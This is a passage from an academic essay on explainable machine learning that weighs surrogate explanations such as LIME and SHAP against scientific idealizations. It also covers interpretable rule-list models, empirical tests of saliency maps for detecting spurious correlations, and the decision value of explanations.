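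Fleisher grants that LIME's linear models work differently from a network and sometimes mispredict its output, but defends them on the grounds that a model with both faults can still give significant understanding.

### Useful falsehoods in physics and biology

On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causal patterns, which are regularities in what changes when someone intervenes. Understanding comes in degrees. A student who learns Newton's mechanics understands falling objects better than before, although the theory is strictly false.

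Gases are the standard example. Take one mole of carbon dioxide, which is 44 grams, at a temperature of 300 K, or 27°C. The ideal gas law gives its pressure as

P = RT / V

where T is the temperature, V the volume and R a constant. To derive the law, physicists assume that the molecules take up no room and never attract one another. Both assumptions are false. The van der Waals equation corrects for them:

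P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, but a closer one than the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide, its constant b, the room the molecules take up, is about 0.043 litres, and its constant a, which measures their attraction, is about 3.64 bar litres².

| Volume | Temperature | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 300 K | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | +0.4% |
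| 10 litres | 300 K | 2.49 bar | 2.47 bar | +1.0% |
| 0.5 litres | 300 K | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | +25% |
| 0.5 litres | 1,000 K | 166 bar | 167 bar | −0.6% |

At 300 K, the ideal gas law's false assumptions hardly affect the pressure when the gas fills 25 litres, and somebody who sees this has learned something true about thin gases. In half a litre, the law is useless for most engineering. The error is also predictable. While it is small, it is about 0.1 litre divided by the volume, so an engineer who can tolerate a 1% error can use the law down to ten litres. The range of conditions in which the error is tolerable is the law's domain of validity.

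In the last row of the table, at 1,000 K, the ideal law is accurate again even in half a litre, because the two effects it leaves out nearly cancel. The room the molecules take up raises the pressure by about 15.5 bar, and their attraction lowers it by about 14.6 bar. It would be wrong to infer from the good fit that attraction makes no difference.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a falsehood like the ideal gas useful. Michael Strevens has the strictest view, that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to what is being explained. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) uses this view as a test case. The ideal gas model meets Strevens's standard in the example of the gas in 25 litres. Angela Potochnik also accepts idealizations that distort things that do make a difference. For example, vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not, and biologists explain how this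 evolved by treating it as a repeated game in which returning favours pays. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but the modellers leave them out because their effects would hide the pattern.

Catherine Elgin calls false models that aid understanding "felicitous falsehoods" and holds that science cannot do without them. She considers a model "true enough" if its departures from the truth don't matter for the purpose at hand. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies the idea to subway maps. A subway map must show the right lines, stations and intersections, but it distorts distances and tunnel routes, so it is true enough for working out where to change trains but not for deciding whether to walk.

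### Fleisher's three marks, applied to LIME

Fleisher names three things that idealizations do for understanding, and treats their presence as evidence, though not proof, that a falsehood is a useful idealization rather than a mistake.

An idealization simplifies, and so does LIME, whose linear models a person could work through with pen and paper. But simplicity is weak evidence of idealization, as Fleisher admits, because it is easy to invent a simple model that is plainly false. For example, a program that printed "income too low" after every refusal would be simpler than LIME's models, but it would be false.

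An idealization can also show which factors make no difference. When a physicist sets the attraction between molecules to zero, competent readers know that real molecules attract one another, so they take the zero as a signal that attraction is unimportant here. LIME gives most features a weight of zero, or greys out most of a picture, and Fleisher reads this as the same signal. The comparison is doubtful for two reasons. First, LIME's user limits the number of features in advance, so a feature may get a zero only because it ranked sixth when the user asked for five. Second, the signal works in physics because readers already know that the zero is false. An applicant who sees a zero for postcode doesn't know whether the network uses postcode, and will probably conclude that it doesn't.

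Finally, an idealization can isolate one pattern among many, as the bat model does. This is the best part of Fleisher's case. A network contains a huge number of regularities, most of which interest only researchers. LIME considers only small changes to one application, and these are the changes an applicant can usually make. It ignores what would happen if her income were ten times higher, which may matter a great deal to how the network behaves in general but not to her. LIME therefore leaves out things that make a difference, which Potochnik allows and Strevens does not. The defence still requires the network to behave roughly like a straight line over the range of those small changes, because otherwise the pattern LIME isolates doesn't exist.

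Fleisher argues that nothing rules out LIME succeeding in principle, but doesn't claim that it usually succeeds. Attribution methods often disagree, people can manipulate them, and successful uses "may (or may not) be relatively rare at the moment". Fleisher's argument refutes the claim that a false surrogate is bound to fail, but a bank still has to show that its own surrogate works.

### Known and unknown limits

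Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare approximations of networks with scientific models, but they are more pessimistic, expecting most current methods to produce explanations that are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, they sort a model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match it, and those whose status is unknown. Physicists can classify most properties of the ideal gas model. Pressure does rise as volume falls, real molecules do attract one another, and the formula above shows roughly how much the mismatch matters at any volume. For a surrogate of a loan network, the status of nearly every property is unknown. The income weight might hold for a £500 raise but fail for a £5,000 one, and the bar chart would look the same in both cases.

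People have also tested the gas law on many gases for well over a century, and each new user can draw on the results. But LIME fits a new surrogate to each application, so nobody has tested the one the applicant receives, and she can learn little about it from LIME's general record.

On the other hand, a surrogate is easy to test. A bank can rerun its network a million times overnight and record where the straight line stops fitting, whereas a biologist can't rerun the evolution of vampire bats. So the limits of an attribution are usually unknown because nobody has tested for them, or because nobody has told the reader the results. This complaint is weaker than the rationalization objection but more practical.

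### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan begins with a simplification that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing, the modellers let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the cut-off. A 5-kilometre limit is no more false than the assumption that gas molecules never interact, but it distorted the comparison between roads and farms that people used the model to make.

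In the SIDEs framework ("Separating Idealization from Deceptive Explanations"), Sullivan asks what an explanation is for, what kind of idealization it uses and why that kind suits the purpose, whether it passes a measurable test, and whether its readers understand its purpose and limits. An idealization fails if it falls short on any of these criteria or if they don't fit together. For the measurable test, Sullivan turns Strevens's view into three possible rules, in which b is the black box and e is the explanation model.

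- **Map:** e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any selection of those that e marks as irrelevant.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

The Map test is a poor way to separate idealization from deception. Rudin's argument shows that no simple surrogate of a complicated network will pass it, and even the ideal gas law fails, with an error of 0.4% for the gas in 25 litres. Allowing a tolerance helps, but then the hot gas in half a litre passes, although its molecules interact strongly. The Elimination test is closer to what a reader wants to know. For the machine that fails if either of two parts is faulty, LIME's near-zero weights correctly imply that repairing one part won't fix it, but wrongly imply that repairing both won't either. Elimination catches this error because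 it also covers combinations of features.

A bank could run this test on an application with twenty features. If the explanation names three of them, the other seventeen give 131,072 combinations, and a computer can try all of them or a sample. The bank would still have to decide what value to substitute when income is removed, a problem SHAP also has.

Sullivan concludes that, by these standards, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all risk widespread failure. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. For the map standard, Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best method reached about 85% agreement with the black box, with LIME often lower. For the elimination standard, Sullivan knew of no direct test and relies partly on experiments in which researchers managed to keep LIME and SHAP from detecting a classifier's most important feature. Those experiments show that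 a dishonest bank could do the same, but they don't measure how often the methods fail on a network that nobody has rigged.

The part of the framework about purpose seems more secure. Suppose a network refused a woman a loan mainly because of her sex, but she would also have been approved if she had paid off a debt. Telling her to pay off the debt would be sound advice but a very poor explanation of the decision. Sullivan would accept it if the bank made clear that it was only advice.

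Sullivan also suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. Each method could then meet a less demanding standard. But nobody has a rule for combining attributions that conflict, and several explanations at once can overload a reader. Using several methods is therefore more likely to help an engineer auditing the network than the applicant.

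### Does understanding have to be true?

All this assumes that a false model can give understanding, which some philosophers deny. Non-factivists hold that even a radical departure from the truth need not prevent understanding, while quasi-factivists require at least the central claims to be true. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, describe the ideal gas law as arguably the main case in dispute. They defend the non-factivist view, arguing that some false proposition provides understanding of a thing, and that people would not understand the thing better if they dropped the proposition or replaced it with a more accurate one.

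Kareem Khalifa helped to write that defence but rejects it elsewhere. Sullivan and Khalifa (2018), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that falsehoods, as such, contribute only non-epistemic value, such as convenience, to understanding. Physicists can write the pressure of a gas as a series of increasingly accurate terms and watch the later terms shrink as the gas gets thinner. They can then show that interactions hardly matter in 25 litres without pretending that the interactions don't exist. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, takes a middle position, arguing that science's models are pervasively inaccurate but that the understanding people get from them is often true.

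Whether a false model can give real understanding matters less for loan decisions than it might seem. The claim "The network adds up weighted features" is false, but a narrower one may be true, such as "For incomes within £5,000 of yours, each extra £1,000 raises the score by about two points." This narrower claim contains most of what an applicant could use. If the bank can support such a claim, both sides of the debate can agree that the applicant has understood something. Otherwise, neither side has much reason to credit the surrogate model.

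The non-factivist definition also provides a useful test, which is whether a more accurate statement would do better. For the machine that fails only if both parts are faulty, the exact Shapley values are ½ and ½. "It fails only when both parts are faulty" is just as short and entirely true, and a mechanic can see from it that one repair is enough. The scores may have other uses, but a mechanic has no reason to prefer them. The ideal gas law is different, because for a gas in 25 litres the more accurate equation takes more work and gives almost the same answer.

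In philosophy of science, an explanation traditionally has to be true, but Páez thinks opaque models make this impossible. Páez therefore argues that researchers should aim for understanding instead, and judge a surrogate model by how well it fits the original, what its users learn about its limitations, and how well the intended users can follow it. Newtonian physics is not strictly true, but an engineer can surely use it to find out why a bridge collapsed.

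If explanations are judged only by their practical value, a useful deception would count as a good explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random words to make correct outputs look convincing, and it improves its users' decisions. Páez has two safeguards that would exclude it: a surrogate model must be as faithful as possible to the original, and it must be "absolutely transparent" about its limitations. The random highlights fail on both. But these safeguards reintroduce a requirement of truth, because Páez allows a surrogate to be false only if the statement of where it fails is true.

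Being open about limitations is also harder than being sincere. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes deliberate deception from unintentional deception, which can arise from technical limits, human biases and an organization's priorities. Making an explanation faithful can also conflict with making it understandable. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, warns of faithful accounts that no one can use and readable accounts only weakly tied to what the model did.

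Páez is stricter than the word "pragmatic" suggests. Methods that only relate inputs to outputs give what he calls functional understanding, and he thinks settling for that means trusting the model like an oracle. Hatherley and colleagues, by contrast, count better functional understanding as a real benefit of post-hoc explanations in medicine. Their view seems more convincing. Boyle's law, which dates from the 1660s, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume without reference to molecules, and it is hard to believe that people who learned it understood nothing new. But Páez is right about the risk that a pattern in past data may not hold in new conditions, and someone who knows only the pattern will get no warning.

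### Models that people can read directly

Rudin would avoid the problem. She argues that organizations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Designers restrict the form of such a model so that people can follow it. The model is then its own explanation, so there is no second model that could misrepresent it.

One example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. Nobody wrote these rules by hand. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the list of rules that minimizes

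(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard, but CORELS can prove that no rule list it could have built does better on this measure. For the records from Broward County, Florida, the search and proof took under a minute.

The three rules were about as accurate there as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, over half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error (about 73%, assuming 130 independent entries). This is a good argument against COMPAS but weaker evidence about neural networks, because secrecy, not complexity, makes COMPAS opaque. As Rudin says, experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it.

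Rudin also describes a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize even though the organizers had not asked for them. In another of Rudin's cases, a project on failures of New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and its most accurate models were simple.

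Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to explain why simple models so often do as well as more complex ones. She argues that when a great many models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one.

Babic and colleagues accept much of this for predictions from structured data with meaningful features, such as a few patient records. They deny that it extends to images or genetic sequences, where simple models may be much less accurate. They would use a black-box network to detect irregular heartbeats if it were more accurate. But they would use a readable model to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance.

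For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But they also learn their own measure of similarity, so a reader can see which throats were matched without knowing why the network rated them as similar. Lists of rules also vary in readability, and Páez notes that a very long one can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

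Most of these comparisons date from 2018 or earlier and can't settle how today's methods compare on a new task, but they are relevant to who should have to make the comparison. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a demanding version of Rudin's proposal, under which nobody could use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This is almost impossible to prove. CORELS can rule out better rule lists, but not better interpretable models of every other kind. Rudin also proposes a milder rule, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A bank could do this easily because loan applications are structured data with meaningful features. Before explaining a refusal by its network, it could fit an additive model to the same records and publish how many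 more defaults the network predicts.

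## Using an uncertain explanation to find faults and form hypotheses

Suppose the bank keeps its network because it predicts many more defaults than the additive model does. While looking for faults, its engineers notice that an attribution gives postcode a high score in a surprising number of refusals. The attribution may well be wrong, but they don't have to trust it. They can change only the postcodes in a thousand old applications and rerun the network. If the outputs change, the network uses postcode, however good or bad the attribution was. The engineers lose only an afternoon if the outputs stay the same.

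When the attributions contain nothing suspicious, the engineers have no such test to run, because they don't know which feature to change. The network may be sound, or it may have a fault that the method can't detect.

### How much a flag should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on this. Suppose that 10% of models like the bank's have a serious fault, and that the explanation method flags 60% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. (These figures are invented.) Then

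P(fault | flag) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

P(fault | no flag) = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.85 ≈ 4.7%

Out of 1,000 models, the method flags 60 faulty ones and 90 sound ones. Most flags are false alarms, but engineers who check those 150 models will find 60 faults. They would have to check about 600 models at random to find as many. Of the 850 models without a flag, 40 (4.7%) are still faulty, and a bank that worries about a 10% chance of a serious fault may find that risk too high as well.

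A missing flag is weak evidence here because the method misses 40% of faults. It would be stronger evidence if the method missed fewer. The next table varies the detection rate and keeps the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Share of faulty models flagged | Chance of a fault after a flag | Chance of a fault after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% | 8.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
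| 99% | 52% | 0.12% |

Engineers who have no idea what the detection rate is can't tell whether the absence of a flag has cut the risk to about one in 800 or left it unchanged. They are equally unsure how much to trust a flag, but they can check it by testing the feature it names.

Repeating the inspection may not help. If the method's errors are independent between inspections, a second inspection without a flag lowers the probability from 4.7% to about 2.1%. But if the method always catches some kinds of fault and never catches others, the second inspection will give the same result as the first, and the probability will stay at 4.7% however many times the engineers repeat it.

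### Snow and X-ray markers

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately planted the best-known fault that an explanation has exposed. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

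This is good evidence that an explanation can help people notice a fault, but the conditions were very favourable. Snow is easy to see and to name, and the two mistakes already suggested it. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so we can't tell from the experiment how often an explanation would raise a false alarm. Some of them might have distrusted a sound classifier if LIME had highlighted a patch of snow.

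Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a decision that engineers face. It compared the classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism with a version trained on data with many of the misleading words removed. On posts held back from training, the original scored 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%, so anyone choosing by accuracy on those posts would have picked the original. But on newly collected web pages about the same topics, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. People recruited online, without expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier after seeing explanations of a few posts.

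Explanations have also exposed faults that nobody planted. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. When DeGrave's team swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so details of the source predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps gave the researchers a reason to try the swap, which then established the fault.

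### Faults that nobody suspects

A snowy background is easy to notice once LIME has highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations also help an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. They planted one of three cues in a model's training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one task, judging bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted the tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. The other tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

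To check that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in a different class. They counted the model as faulty if adding the cue switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. They counted a model as sound only if its answer switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They tested four saliency methods, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, and influence functions rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. When an X-ray of a hand contained the tag, the faulty model's saliency maps were fairly close to the ideal map, which marks only the tag, with similarity scores from 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical). But the sound model's maps of the same images scored 0.46 to 0.61, so the methods partly marked the tag even when the model ignored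 it. The researchers had difficulty detecting the blur with either saliency maps or TCAV, even when they knew to look for it.

If the engineer's test images don't contain the tag, no saliency map can highlight it. On such images, three of the four methods still gave noticeably different maps for faulty and sound models, but an engineer with a single model has no sound version to compare it with. TCAV is also limited, because it tests only the concepts that the user has thought of. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and offers a score for comparing different types of explanation at this task. The score also relies on comparing faulty models with sound ones, so a high score would show only that the explanations contain the information, not that an engineer would notice it.

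Adebayo's team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only some of the participants about possible misleading cues. The median ratings were as follows (SmoothGrad is one of the saliency methods):

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
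|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues use a strict standard, counting an explanation as working only if the participants who saw it rejected the faulty model. They conclude that no explanation worked without a warning, and that only TCAV worked when participants were warned. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. A median rating of 3 wouldn't stop a deployment, but it might lead someone to run another test.

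These results also mean that a method's detection rate depends on the fault, the test images and what the user already suspects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how to measure the rate for text by planting known words as shortcuts, verifying that the model uses them and checking whether the attribution ranks them near the top. That gives a reliable rate for faults like the planted ones, but the bank would still have to guess how closely its own network's faults resemble them.

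### Newer tests

The false-alarm rate may be a bigger problem than the 2022 results suggested. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut. Their score on a standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

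The team then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. Watermarked pixels received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2% or 3%. The results resembled those of an edge detector, as did some of the saliency maps in the 2018 tests.

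In the Bayes example, if a method flags sound models as often as faulty ones, the probability of a fault stays at 10% after every flag. Clark and colleagues found a difference in the right direction, but it was far too small for an engineer to rely on.

Some of these highlights may still be faithful. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training did worse when half the test images had one (0.87, down from 0.90), so the watermark was affecting their outputs. An attribution that marks it could be a correct account of the computation. It is still a false alarm for an engineer looking for shortcuts, who can check for this as DeGrave's team did, by changing the suspicious feature and seeing what happens.

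A radiologist, unlike an engineer, needs to know whether the output in front of her is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They evaluated 303,768 decisions by each classifier, at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the classifiers' reported findings were false positives, so a warning sign would have been very useful. The team measured how concentrated each saliency map was on the chest, since a classifier that relies on other parts of the image is presumably more likely to be mistaken.

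At the NIH, map concentration separated correct findings from false ones about as well as chance. The classifier's own confidence did better, though not especially well. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one classifier's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. Combining the two measures didn't help. Among findings with similar confidence, those with concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often at the NIH but less often in Hanoi, so an error detector tuned at the NIH did worse in Hanoi when it used map concentration.

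The maps in this study had passed the randomization test but still weren't useful for catching errors. However, Chapagai and colleagues used a rather crude summary of each map, which would not reveal that a classifier relied on the wrong part of the chest. A radiologist might learn more from the full map.

Engineers can also look for patterns across many explanations. SpRAy sorts attribution maps into clusters, which may reveal a group of images that the model classifies for an odd reason. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the misleading cue. Explanations were more useful for repairing a model, where correction methods that used them generally did better than methods that didn't. The most consistent one adds altered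 images to the training set to break the link between the cue and the answer. However, most of the methods they compared need labels showing which images contain the cue, so someone has to find the fault before using them.

### From the network to the world

When DeGrave's team confirmed that the networks relied on markers, they learned something about the networks. Scientists usually want to learn about whatever a network predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin argue that an explanation can't take them that far by itself. Let f be the phenomenon, h the trained network and g the explanation. Then

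f ← h ← g

where each arrow means "approximates". Reliability compares the outputs of h with the outcomes of f, and faithfulness compares g with h. Neither comparison takes any account of how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. A perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable network would therefore still not show that the network works as the phenomenon does.

Testing at more hospitals can expose some mismatches, as it did with the markers. But if sick patients everywhere lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones, a network that relies on posture and a network that relies on signs of disease will make the same predictions at every hospital. A faithful explanation would reveal that one of them relies on posture, but not that posture is irrelevant to the disease. To tell the two networks apart by their predictions, researchers need an image of a sick patient in the same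 position as a healthy one. They could edit an existing image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require some knowledge of the disease or of why posture varies, which researchers can't get from the network.

Even a network that matched the phenomenon in every possible case could work differently inside. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up and off otherwise. One model might check whether at least one switch is up and then rule out the case where both are. Another might check whether the switches differ. Both models are right for all four settings, but faithful explanations of them would describe different steps. Finding out how the light is wired would require inspecting the wiring.

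This seems right about mechanisms. It is less convincing about counterfactual relations, meaning what would happen if something were different, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. Both models correctly predict what the light will do if someone flips a switch, and for many practical purposes nobody needs to know more. (A model that has only observed people using the switches is in a weaker position, because it may have learned their habits.)

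Oh and Jin also consider a network that its designers forced to follow the phenomenon's known causal structure. A faithful explanation of that network might well describe the phenomenon correctly. But the designers put the structure there, so finding it in the explanation isn't a discovery.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which show how it does. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, takes an example from Sullivan, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In Schelling's model, people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model is a how-possibly explanation, since a real city may be segregated because of its housing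 laws or its lenders. It becomes a how-actually explanation only with evidence that people in that city move for the reasons in the model.

Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she argues that it is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a network's help, rather than the network's complexity or opacity. If she is right, scientists who want to understand a disease should spend less effort on working out how the network operates and more on experiments that connect its patterns to the disease. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which, like Boyle's law, describe a regularity without giving its mechanism.

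Oh and Jin are stricter than Sullivan about how-possibly explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable network becomes a serious hypothesis about the world only if it also fits with existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or could be tested by experiment. The last condition is easy to meet, and a specific claim about a molecule usually can meet it.

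### A new class of antibiotics

A search for new antibiotics followed this path from explanation to experiment. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarizes the study, which Wong, Collins and their colleagues published in *Nature*. The team first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which killed human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input, and then used the networks to score 12,076,365 other compounds. They kept the 3,646 compounds, about one in 3,300, that had high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a new kind of structure and properties suitable for a drug.

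For 380 of these, they computed what they call a rationale, a fragment of the molecule that accounts for a large share of the score. To find it, a search program repeatedly removed atoms and bonds from the molecule and ran the network on what remained. The team then tested this subset in the laboratory and found that the approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries. They concentrated on one promising rationale, which two of the compounds shared. Both compounds worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and one of them reduced MRSA infections in two experiments on mice.

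The predictions alone would have given the team a ranked list of molecules. The rationale added a claim about which fragment of the molecule mattered. If that fragment is responsible, other compounds that contain it should tend to work too, even those not on the list, and chemists can make variants to test this. The rationale therefore let the team propose a class of antibiotics rather than just two promising compounds. A chemist might have spotted the shared fragment without help, but probably not by looking through thousands of candidates.

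The rationale could easily have been wrong. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests explanation methods on molecular models that respond to a known pattern of atoms, so the correct explanation is known in advance. Two methods designed for graph networks, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, mostly did no better than chance. Integrated Gradients did much better overall, but for one molecule it scored a carbon atom outside the pattern higher than the nitrogen group inside it. Wong and Collins's search works differently from these methods, so the results don't show how often it fails. Their case for the antibiotics doesn't depend on the search's failure rate, because the evidence that the compounds kill bacteria comes from tests in bacteria and mice.

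The rationale also didn't explain how the compounds work. The networks had no information about biological mechanisms, and only further laboratory studies showed that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. Wong and Collins add that predicting activity in other conditions, such as in the presence of blood serum proteins, remains important for judging the compounds' clinical potential. The lack of a rationale for the other 3,266 compounds that passed the filters is no evidence that they would fail.

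## What explanations do to the decisions of the people who read them

The chemists who searched for new antibiotics could test an explanation in the laboratory before relying on it, but a radiologist with a queue of X-rays or a loan officer with forty applications has to decide within minutes. For them, the value of an explanation is how much it improves their decisions. This is the average score of the decisions people make with the explanation, minus their average score on the same cases when they see only the system's output. The score can be accuracy alone, or it can count a missed tumour as worse than a needless scan. Some explanations have a negative value by this measure, because people make worse decisions with them than without them.

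### When overruling pays

Suppose an AI adviser is right in 80% of cases, and a person deciding alone is right in 70%. If she knows nothing else, she should always follow the adviser. Now she also gets explanations. When one looks odd to her, such as a heatmap that highlights the corner of an X-ray, she decides for herself. Otherwise, she follows the adviser.

Suppose first that explanations look odd in half of the cases the adviser gets wrong and in 5% of those it gets right. Out of 1,000 cases, the explanation then looks odd in 100 that the adviser gets wrong and 40 that it gets right. She decides these 140 cases herself and gets 98 right. She follows the adviser in the other 860, and it is right in 760 of them. Her total is 858 correct decisions, or about 86%.

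Now suppose that explanations look odd in 20% of cases whether the adviser is right or wrong. She follows it in 800 cases, of which 640 are right, and gets 140 of the other 200 right herself. Her total is 780, or 78%, but she would have got 80% right by ignoring the explanations and always following the adviser.

More generally, let a be the adviser's accuracy and h the person's own. Let w be the share of wrong cases in which the explanation looks odd, and r the share of right ones. Her gain over always following is

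h(1 − a)w − (1 − h)ar

The first term counts the adviser's mistakes she corrects, and the second counts the correct answers she spoils. With the figures above, the gain is 0.14w − 0.24r, so explanations help only if they look odd at least 1.7 times as often in wrong cases as in right ones. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be above 8. The explanations that added almost six points to an 80% adviser would add only 0.3 points to this one. As systems become more accurate, their explanations must separate right outputs from wrong ones much more sharply to be worth acting on.

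The calculation assumes that she is right 70% of the time even in the cases the adviser gets wrong. But the same cases will often be hard for both. If she is right in only 40% of the cases the adviser gets wrong, and in 77.5% of the others, her own accuracy is still 70%, but the better explanations bring her to 83% instead of 86%.

### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this way of thinking into a general method. A researcher first specifies the decision: the possible states of the world, the actions available, the payoff u(a, s) of taking action a in state s, and how probable each state is. The method then compares real people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each piece of information goes with each state and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. If the ideal reasoner sees information V, the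 average payoff is

R(V) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | V] ]

The outer average is over the cases. The ideal reasoner with no information about the individual case must take the same action every time, which gives a baseline, R(∅).

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a value of 1 if it finds disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, and doing no biopsy has a value of 0.5. The doctor should therefore order one whenever the probability of disease is above 50%. An explanation that raises her estimate from 60% to 90% may be very informative, but it has no value here because she would have ordered the biopsy anyway.

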